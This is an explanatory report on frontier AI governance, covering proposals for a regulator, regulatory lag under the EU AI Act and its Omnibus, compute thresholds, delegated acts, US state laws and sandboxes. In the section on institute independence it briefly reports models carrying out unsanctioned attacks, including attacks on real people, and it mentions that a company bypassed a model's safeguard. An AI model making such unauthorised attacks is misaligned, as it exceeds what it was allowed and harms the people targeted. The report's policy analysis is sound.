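A regulator can use an institute's finding as evidence in a case, but the public examples so far began with companies' own disclosures. In autumn 2026, the EU AI Office, which can impose fines, questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins they had disclosed. An institute's evaluation could support such a case by showing that a developer should have foreseen a danger, but the regulator would still have to prove that the developer had broken a legal duty.

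### Four proposals for who should decide

After the Fable 5 suspension, the heads of the leading AI companies broadly agreed that the federal government should regulate them, but they disagreed about who should have the authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in a June essay for a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said such a process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

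In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body instead. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US financial firms fund and the government oversees. AI developers would pay for the new body, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US.

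The White House Accord of September 2026 relies on auditors whom the companies appoint and who report to the companies' boards. If testing remained voluntary, the institutes' role would not change.

| Proposal | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal agency | Separate from developers, but open to political pressure | Would need to recruit testers or take over existing teams | Slow to set up, because Congress must pass a law | Could block a release |
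| Hassabis's standards body | Developers pay, but most board members are independent | Technical experts on the board | Up to 30 days per model; planned start by the end of 2026 | None at first, then a condition of access to the US market |
| White House Accord | Developers appoint the auditors | Depends on the auditors | Could start without a new law | None of its own |
| Continued voluntary testing | Public funding, but dependence on developers for access | Experienced teams with access to government secrets | Days to weeks per model | None |

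The difference in legal force matters most when a developer disagrees with the tester. If OpenAI had decided to release GPT-6.1 Astra despite its poor results, Amodei's agency could have stopped the release, but Hassabis's body could have done so only after its tests became compulsory. An auditor could have warned OpenAI's board, and AISI could have warned the company and the British government.

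Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that a voluntary body would be enough. According to TechCentral, he observed that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because non-compliance had real penalties. Hassabis proposes making the tests compulsory later, but that would need support from a government that has shown little enthusiasm for formal regulation. He has also not explained how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

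Legal force can also be misused. Anthropic said its negotiations over Fable 5 had no rules or protocol, and the R Street Institute, a US think tank, warned that the government could use the same method against any company it found inconvenient. Published tests would make decisions more predictable. But creating a standards body or a new agency would not remove the existing export-control powers, which Congress would have to restrict separately.

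Testing only before release would not be enough under any of the four proposals. Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguard after launch, and CAISI found flaws in the released version of ChatGPT Agent. Hassabis's plan does include a managed process for fixing problems found later.

The government may add its own checks to the accord. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that auditors could report to boards while officials verified compliance and pursued enforcement. MeriTalk reports that he also pointed to existing product-liability laws, which let people seek compensation for harm from defective products. Such checks would make the accord depend less on the companies, but the task force was still considering the option when Kupor described it.

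### Are the institutes too close to the developers?

Critics fear that the institutes could be captured, meaning they would begin to serve the companies they test. An institute needs developers' permission to test unreleased closed models, and it recruits from the same small group of experts as developers do. In its first months, AISI hired leaders from DeepMind. It has since deepened a research partnership with the company and formed another with Microsoft. Staff who hope to work for a developer later might also hesitate to offend it.

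One reply is that working closely with a company improves the tests. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and the two teams met about once a week. A real attacker would have had none of this, so AISI could find flaws before criminals did. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be hard to compel engineers to cooperate in this way.

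The institutes can also report unflattering results. AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks and still tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch less than two months later, so OpenAI evidently did not end AISI's access over the finding. Anthropic left AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1 soon after AISI reported on Mythos 5's attacks on real people, but the White House's policy on foreign access could also explain this.

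CAISI's work on Chinese models answers only part of the charge. CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, but its mandate is to support American industry against foreign competitors, and criticizing a Chinese model does not risk its access to American ones. Its independence from OpenAI or Anthropic is easier to judge from what it publishes about their models.

Even a long list of critical publications would not show whether an institute treats a company's unresolved problems more gently than its repaired ones, because outsiders cannot compare the list with the findings the institute kept private. Institutes could make that comparison possible by publishing a log of every test, with the dates when they reported serious problems and when the developer fixed them. The log could still serve this purpose without the technical details that would help an attacker.

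## Why binding rules fall behind

Regulatory lag is the time between a change in a technology and a rule that takes account of it. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, more than five years later. Scholars had described this kind of lag decades earlier.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The "pacing problem" is the mismatch between fast technology and slow law. An article in The Bridge (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes on this mismatch: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) argues that new technologies develop ever faster while lawmaking, if anything, slows down. Legislatures are often gridlocked, regulations are hard to change once adopted, and court cases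 are slow. As a result, regulators apply outdated rules to some problems, and nobody properly oversees others.

A rule falls behind when it depends on a fact that the technology has changed, or when the technology creates a harm that no rule covers. Rapid technological change alone does not put a law out of date. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) notes that not every technology leads to litigation. A speed limit, for example, still applies when cars get faster.

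David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that while a technology is still easy to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time people can see the consequences, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge gave the example of cars. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used them, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause.

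*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) calls the Collingridge dilemma, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but being able to pass laws overnight would solve only the pacing problem. A parliament with that ability in 1908 still would not have known what to write about cars.

To keep technology controllable, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct, according to Genus and Stirling. By that standard, publishing a model's weights is riskier than running the model only on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still change it or switch it off.

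### Four delays in the EU AI Act

A legislature has to notice a change, agree on a rule, bring it into force and enforce it. These steps took the following times for general-purpose models under the AI Act.

| Delay | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | From the first general-purpose models to the first draft that covered them | No exact date |
| Agreeing | Proposal in April 2021 to signature on 13 June 2024 | About 38 months |
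| Bringing into force | Signature to the start of the duties on 2 August 2025 | Almost 14 months |
| Enforcing | Start of the duties to the start of the AI Office's powers on 2 August 2026 | 12 months |

It is hard to say when officials notice that a technology needs rules, because they may know about it long before they see a reason to regulate it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, so part of the delay in noticing overlapped with the time spent agreeing on the rest of the Act.

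The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties began in stages. The staging gave companies time to prepare and the Commission time to hire staff. Developers whose general-purpose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement also takes time after the powers begin. In December 2026, four months after they began, formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic were still only expected.

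An AI safety institute can help most by shortening the time it takes a government to notice a new danger. By testing models before release, it can alert the government within days. It can also help officials draft a rule, but it cannot make a parliament agree or shorten the time companies are given to prepare.

### How the Omnibus moved the high-risk duties

The rules for "high-risk" AI systems will take even longer. These are systems whose failure could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls part of a medical device. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

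| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Time since the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years and 8 months |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years and 4 months |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The AI Act states the high-risk duties in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. That should help the law last, because experts can revise a standard without a vote in parliament. But companies could not easily show that they met the duties until the standards existed, so the law had to wait for a second slow process, and this part of the delay had little to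 do with how fast AI was advancing.

The postponement also exempts more systems. A system already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting those duties. Suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

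The Omnibus shows how fast the EU can legislate under pressure. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The procedure took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. But amending a law is easier than writing one, and the lawmakers had a fixed deadline.

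The Omnibus also adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, because such systems had spread since the EU adopted the Act. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, almost 30 months after the Act was signed.

### A comparison with the length of tasks

One way to judge these delays is to ask how much models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete, grew in the meantime. If the horizon doubles every four months, the 24 months between the Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement contain six doublings:

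2^(24/4) = 2^6 = 64

If a model could handle ten-minute tasks in August 2024, its successor in August 2026 would be able to handle tasks of 10 hours and 40 minutes.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks gives a factor of about 34 over the same period, and the two ends of its range give about 58 and 28. A doubling time of seven months would give a factor of only 11. AISI measured the trend only from late 2024, so it should not be projected back to April 2021.

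The horizon measures success on tasks that testers can score, often in programming or hacking. It is a poor guide to whether a hiring tool discriminates or a model can persuade people. Even a 64-fold increase in the horizon does not mean that the models became 64 times as capable or as dangerous. AISI also had too few long tasks to measure a horizon of almost 11 hours with much confidence.

A law does not lose its force at the same rate as models improve. A duty to assess a model's risks applies equally to a model that works alone for ten minutes and one that works alone for ten hours. But a law that exempted any model unable to work alone for an hour might have exempted every model when parliament passed it and hardly any advanced model two years later. The comparison is therefore most useful as a warning to lawmakers who want to write a specific level of ability into law.

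### How a compute threshold decays

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A floating-point operation is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Lawmakers wanted to cover very capable models, and they used the amount of computation as a proxy because capability had tended to rise with it.

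The link between computation and capability changes as developers find better training methods, data and model designs. Suppose that a certain ability needs *C₀* FLOP today and that training becomes *g* times more efficient each year. After *t* years, the same ability needs:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The table starts with a model exactly at the threshold and shows two possible rates of improvement.

| Years later | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
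|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After two years, a developer could build an equally capable model with about a ninth of the computation at the lower rate, or a thirty-sixth at the higher one, putting it well below the threshold. Researchers can correct for this with "effective compute", which adjusts raw computation for gains in efficiency, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. This is harder to calculate because somebody has to estimate the gains, which may differ between abilities.

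At the same time, the training computation of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate it grows 16-fold in two years, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. The paper cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act has no formula that adjusts it automatically.

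Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the EU wants to supervise only the most advanced models, it should raise the threshold as developers spend more. If it wants to supervise every model with a certain dangerous ability, it should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Some abilities may also become less dangerous over time. A model's ability to find known software flaws matters less once companies have fixed them, but instructions for making a biological weapon could remain dangerous for decades.

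A compute threshold can also miss specialised models. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it under Article 51, which allows a decision based on a model's capabilities or impact. That argument works only if ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model. The Act requires such models to have "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, and a critic could reply that a protein model has neither.

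#### Computation after training

The threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses when it works on a task. In AISI's cyber tests, models solved more tasks when they had a larger token budget. The larger budget did not add to their training computation, so it would not have changed their legal status.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses extra computation on each task. These figures are illustrative, and the actual saving would vary by task. The paper also reports other ways, described by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a capable model while staying under a threshold. A developer can further train a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models or enlarge a model it has already trained.

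The threshold is still worth keeping despite these gaps, though regulators should not rely on it alone. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts, whereas testing capability requires a model that is at least partly trained. Ansari therefore accepts thresholds as an initial filter, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also treats them as one. The filter still depends on honest reporting, because regulators largely rely on developers' own figures.

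### The case for older and more general law

Some scholars think the pacing problem leads governments to write too much new law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which a new technology causes wonder, then fear, then legislation. It argues that the resulting rules are brittle, protect established companies and discourage experiments. It proposes relying instead on the common law, the general principles that judges develop case by case.

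One such principle is negligence, under which courts judge whether someone took reasonable care to avoid harming others. If a company's AI agent damaged a stranger's computer, a court could apply that test without first defining "agent" or counting FLOP. What counts as reasonable care can change as better safeguards become available, without anyone amending the law.

Product law can also last a long time. The EU adopted a directive on liability for defective products in 1985 and did not replace it until 2024. The basic idea, that a manufacturer should pay for harm caused by a defect, survived the arrival of the internet. But even general law sometimes has to change, and the new directive settled the status of software by expressly including it.

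The new EU bans on abusive images offer some support for this view, since the Omnibus acknowledges that the prohibited conduct may already break other laws, including criminal law. But a criminal case usually concerns the person who made an image, while the bans also reach the company that supplies the system and apply before anyone has to prove harm to a particular victim.

Liability is a weaker protection against very large or irreversible harm. Courts normally award compensation after an accident, and a developer may not have enough money to pay for a disaster. Victims may also struggle to prove which model caused the harm. General duties can leave companies unsure what to do until courts issue the first judgments, and slow courts are part of the pacing problem.

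Another objection is that lawmakers should wait for a technology to mature, because acting too early would be a mistake. Fairfield, a legal scholar, describes this view but argues that law can keep up with technology, and he warns that the gap will widen unless the work of adapting the law begins now. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, objects that people have spent decades repeating the unexamined claim that law cannot keep up. The EU passed the Omnibus much faster than the Act, so lag depends on political priorities and the size of a bill as well as on technology.

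Regulating in haste is risky because a mistaken rule can be hard to remove. Companies that have already paid to comply may prefer to keep it as a burden on new competitors. According to the text of the Omnibus, the AI Act's definition of a "safety component" was so unclear that it risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. The EU corrected the definition before the high-risk duties applied, so the error probably did limited damage. Had the duties started on time, some companies might have spent money on compliance that lawmakers never meant to require.

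General duties do not remove the need for precise limits. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, without listing every test they must run. That duty should become outdated slowly, but the main factor in deciding which developers it covers is a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations used in training, which will become outdated much faster.

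## Legal methods for keeping binding rules current

A legislature can update a law by passing another one, as the EU did with the Omnibus in just over eight months. To avoid repeating that process for every technical detail, lawmakers can let another body change the details, require a review by a fixed date, or word a duty so that what it requires changes with the technology.

### Delegated acts

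A delegated act is a rule that the European Commission adopts under a power in an existing EU law. It can change only the "non-essential" parts of that law. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Article 52(4) lets it revise the criteria for designating individual models as posing systemic risk.

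These powers survived the Omnibus, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 97 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts from every member state and adopts the act.
2. It notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote.
3. Either institution can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
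4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both say early that they will not object.

The objection period usually adds three to six months to the Commission's drafting time. At the current growth rate of training computation, a new threshold could be off by a factor of two by the time it takes effect, a small error compared with the tenfold increase some researchers have proposed.

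A more serious weakness is that Article 51(3) sets no date by which the Commission must review the threshold. In July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold was still 10^25. The Commission may have had good reasons for keeping it, but it did not have to explain them by any particular date. By contrast, lawmakers did set a deadline in the Omnibus, which requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which high-risk duties it will relax for products that other EU laws already regulate equally well.

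The Commission also cannot use delegated acts to ban a new practice, because these acts cannot amend Article 5, which contains the bans. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Act requires a review of Article 5. But when apps that create fake nude images of real people spread, the EU needed a full amending law to prohibit them.

### Designating a single model

The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to one model without changing the threshold for all the others. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

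The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission can then ask the developer for information and decide whether to designate the model, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

Parliament and the Council have no veto over a designation, so this route can be faster than a delegated act. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and only with new, detailed reasons. Foreign safety institutes have no formal role, but the panel may include information it has gathered itself, so an expert could base an alert on test results that the UK's AISI has published.

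The threshold can also cover models that pose no systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is one of these. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply.

### The EU code of practice and technical standards

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them using methods that reflect "the state of the art". Parliament will not have to amend those words each time testing improves, but developers still need to know which tests currently meet that standard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is meant to specify them.

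The AI Office organises the drafting and can invite developers and national authorities to take part. Academics, civil society groups and other experts can contribute. The Office must encourage revisions, particularly when new standards appear, but Article 56 sets no timetable for them.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, but they must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission must also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

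The Omnibus reduced the legal force the code could have. Previously, the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but the new Article 56(6) removes that power. The Commission now considers the opinion of a board of member-state representatives and publishes its own assessment of whether the code is adequate. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can still write common rules itself.

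According to *The 47 recitals*, lawmakers dropped the requirement for formal approval because they considered it not strictly necessary for a document with such limited legal effect. Following the code does not create a "presumption of conformity", under which authorities assume that a company complies unless they have evidence that it does not. The change probably makes the code easier to revise, since new versions no longer need approval through a formal legal act. But signatories have less assurance that following the code will be enough to comply with the law.

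A harmonised standard does create that presumption. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. Companies can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is available. This method has the clearest record of failure so far, because late standards helped delay the high-risk duties.

The National Law Review reports that the duties on general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable. One likely reason is that the models' developers already had a code to follow. A temporary substitute can therefore keep a law on schedule while experts finish a standard.

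The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay". That speeds up the request, but it cannot ensure that the experts agree on the standards. The new start dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, the EU will have to apply the duties without them or postpone the duties again.

### Yearly reviews in US state law

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU rules but would not bring its developer under SB 53.

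The California Department of Technology must check every year whether these definitions still fit the technology. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the department can only recommend changes, so the legislature must pass any amendment. The European Commission can change its threshold itself but has no fixed date for reviewing it. A law could require a yearly review and also give the reviewing body the power to make changes.

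SB 53 also allows for future federal rules. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If Congress or a federal agency adopts an equivalent or stricter reporting rule, California's emergency services office can let developers comply with that rule instead, without the state having to amend its own law.

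New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both take effect on 1 January 2027. This similarity makes compliance simpler for companies that operate in all three states. But if the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations proves wrong, three legislatures will have to correct it, and they may choose different replacements at different times.

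### Duties based on a company's own framework

All three states also require developers to write their own risk frameworks, a method that needs no official update. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law sets no particular standard for the framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers only have to say whether and how they assess and manage these risks.

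A developer can therefore add a better test as soon as its engineers invent one. It can also adopt an undemanding framework and comply with it fully. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer skips a test it promised to run, but there may be nothing to enforce if the developer never promised the test.

Illinois limits this freedom somewhat. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the subjects that a framework must cover, including cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using a model inside the company. Developers still decide how strict to be on each subject, and they must update the framework every year.

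From 1 January 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to having outsiders verify them. Neither California nor New York has such a requirement. The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

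Audits are a good way to find out whether a developer has broken its commitments. An auditor could establish, for example, that a developer released a model before finishing the tests in its framework. It is less clear whether an auditor could object to a framework that was too weak from the start. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

Two California bills from 2025 addressed who should check AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the Attorney General designate private expert bodies to certify models, and that certified developers gain a defence in some lawsuits. These bodies could have revised their requirements without a vote in the legislature. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

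### Can federal law override the states?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws on frontier models. In 2025, a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI rules without going through Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would displace conflicting state rules such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied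 that the commission has no authority to do this.

Pressure can change a state law even if no court strikes it down. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced the Act with a version based mainly on giving people notice. The update was quick, but EPIC said it dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

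The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version that would make federal law a minimum and let states keep or pass more protective rules.

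Neither version is certain to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which makes a bill that protects stronger state laws more likely to pass, although the president could still veto it.

A federal minimum would let states act first when a new danger appeared. The industry objects to the cost. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that states may define the same AI product differently and that small companies would suffer most. Someone would also have to decide whether a state rule was "more protective" than the federal one. If Illinois required yearly audits and a federal law required continuous monitoring, a court might struggle to decide which was stricter.

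### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so they have to reconsider the rule even if nobody is campaigning for a change.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on an early draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have limited the federal override of state laws to three years, a compromise between a permanent override and none. Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker from Utah, still thought this was too long. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If the time horizon of the best models keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 500-fold in three years. The trend may not last that long, but states could face very different systems by the time they regained their powers.

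A sunset clause works well only if the legislature reviews the rule carefully before it expires. A deadlocked legislature could let a useful protection lapse, or a busy one could renew an outdated rule without examining it. Companies may also postpone an expensive safety measure if they expect the rule requiring it to expire.

The AI Act gives the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts for five years from August 2024. The Commission must report on this power at least nine months before the period ends. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects, which reverses the usual default. Either institution can also withdraw the power at any time, although delegated acts already in force remain valid. Automatic renewal prevents the power from lapsing by accident, but it also means the power could continue for decades without anyone voting for it again.

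### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company can develop and test an AI system before selling it. The company and the supervising authority first agree on a plan that sets out the aims, methods, conditions and duration. Each EU country must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline, but can share one with other countries.

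An EU sandbox relaxes the rules mainly by protecting companies from fines. If a company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act. The company still has to compensate anyone it harms. The authority can stop a trial if it reveals a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.

A sandbox can show officials where a rule works badly, but it does not change the rule. National authorities must report on their sandboxes every year and can recommend changes to the Act or its delegated acts. This route is slow, because if a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, its first report is not due until August 2028. The Commission also does not have to adopt the recommendations.

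Sandboxes also suit products better than frontier models. A hospital supplier could use one to test a diagnostic tool under supervision. The AI Office is allowed, but not required, to open an EU-level sandbox for systems whose developer also built the underlying model. Companies volunteer for sandboxes, so officials will learn little about developers that avoid them.

### Example: a dangerous model below the threshold

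Suppose an institute tests a general-purpose model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than half the EU threshold. With a large token budget and its safeguards off, the model takes over a well-defended simulated company network in 8 of 10 runs. The institute reports this on 1 March 2027.

#### Under a fixed statute

If the threshold is set by statute and only the legislature can change it, the developer has no new legal duty on 2 March. The institute can warn the company and the government, and the company may fix the problem voluntarily. If the government proposed an amendment on the day of the report and the legislature moved as fast as the EU did with the Omnibus, the change would take effect in early November.

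California would probably need longer. Training the model took far fewer than 10^26 operations, so it would not make its developer a frontier developer under SB 53. The Department of Technology's next yearly recommendations would be due by 1 January 2028, and the legislature would still have to act on them.

#### Under a delegated act

The Commission could lower the threshold to 3 × 10^24. If it took two months to consult experts and adopt the act, the objection period would end around 1 August, or 1 November if Parliament or the Council extended it. With the extension, this route would be only days faster than an amendment that took as long as the Omnibus.

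A lower threshold would also cover every other general-purpose model trained with more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, including many that are probably harmless. Reaching one company this way would create a lot of work for many others, which would have to notify the Commission and either accept the stricter duties or argue for an exception.

Designating only that model would be more precise. The scientific panel could send an alert based on the institute's report, and the Commission could ask the developer for its own test results. The Act sets no deadline for the decision, so it could take weeks or many months. Once the Commission designated the model, the developer would have to assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. If the developer offered to add safeguards, the Commission could make that promise legally binding.

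None of this would recall weights that the developer had already published.

#### Under a duty defined by capability

A law could instead apply to any model that can take over a defended company network in at least half of its attempts, regardless of how much computation its training used. The law's duties would apply to a model from the day it gained this ability, even before the institute tested it, and no official would have to update the law.

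The developer could still dispute the finding. The Wilson interval for 8 successes in 10 runs is about 49% to 94%, so a true success rate just below half remains possible. With 16 successes in 20 runs, the interval would be about 58% to 92%, which would settle that point. The developer might then object that the institute used too many tokens or an unrealistic network. If the law specified the token budget and the network, they would go out of date, much as compute thresholds do.

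Somebody also has to test the model. Requiring every developer to check for every dangerous ability could be too expensive for a university or a small company. If only developers above a compute threshold had to test, this model would again be exempt.

The AI Act already defines its duties partly by capability. A general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model above the compute threshold is only presumed to have them. The capability definition moves with the frontier, so it never needs an update, but it does not necessarily cover an older or smaller model that is dangerous without being among the most advanced. The model in the example might be such a case, and the Commission would then have to use its power to designate it as a systemic risk.

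### Speed, certainty and democratic control

The fastest methods give officials or companies the most freedom, and critics object to this on several grounds.

One objection is that designation creates uncertainty, because a developer can plan around a compute threshold but a designation could arrive after the model is finished. Some uncertainty is unavoidable if the rule is to change as the danger changes. The Commission must already publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk, and it could reduce the uncertainty by also publishing its reasons for each designation, so that other developers could see what might lead to one.

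Democratic control is harder to preserve when elected lawmakers do not choose the new rule. In the EU, Parliament or the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot rewrite it, and they have only a few months to understand a technical change. California leaves the decision to its legislature, which makes updates slower. The concern about democratic control is even stronger for a company framework, which the public can read but cannot reject.

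The law also limits how much power a legislature may delegate. Under the EU treaties, the Commission can amend only non-essential parts of a law. A developer brought under the AI Act by a new threshold might argue that deciding who has duties is an essential political choice. The Commission could reply that Parliament made that choice when it decided to regulate models with systemic risk, and that the threshold only identifies them. This reply is strongest when the Commission can base the new threshold on evidence about what models can do, and would be weaker if the threshold were so low that it covered mostly ordinary models.

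When the US Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A statute that told an agency to regulate "dangerous AI" would be easier to challenge in court than one that named the harms, the evidence required and the measures the agency could impose. This detail makes the law longer and slower to pass, but lawmakers can let the agency choose the tests, which go out of date fastest.

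The power to designate a model is the best of these methods for an urgent finding about that model alone, because the Commission can act without burdening other developers or waiting for a vote. It also relies more than the other methods on the judgement of a few officials. Lawmakers could require the Commission to answer every qualified alert within a fixed time and publish its reasons.

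## How institutes keep tests and guidance current when the law changes

An AI safety institute can lose the legal basis for its work even if its tests are still sound. If an executive order or a minister's decision created the institute, the next government can revoke that order or decision in a day. Its readers work under several legal systems, so an EU amendment can make guidance written in London or Washington wrong. Legislators may also postpone a duty after an institute has written guidance about it, as the EU did with its high-risk rules in July 2026.

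### What survived in the United States

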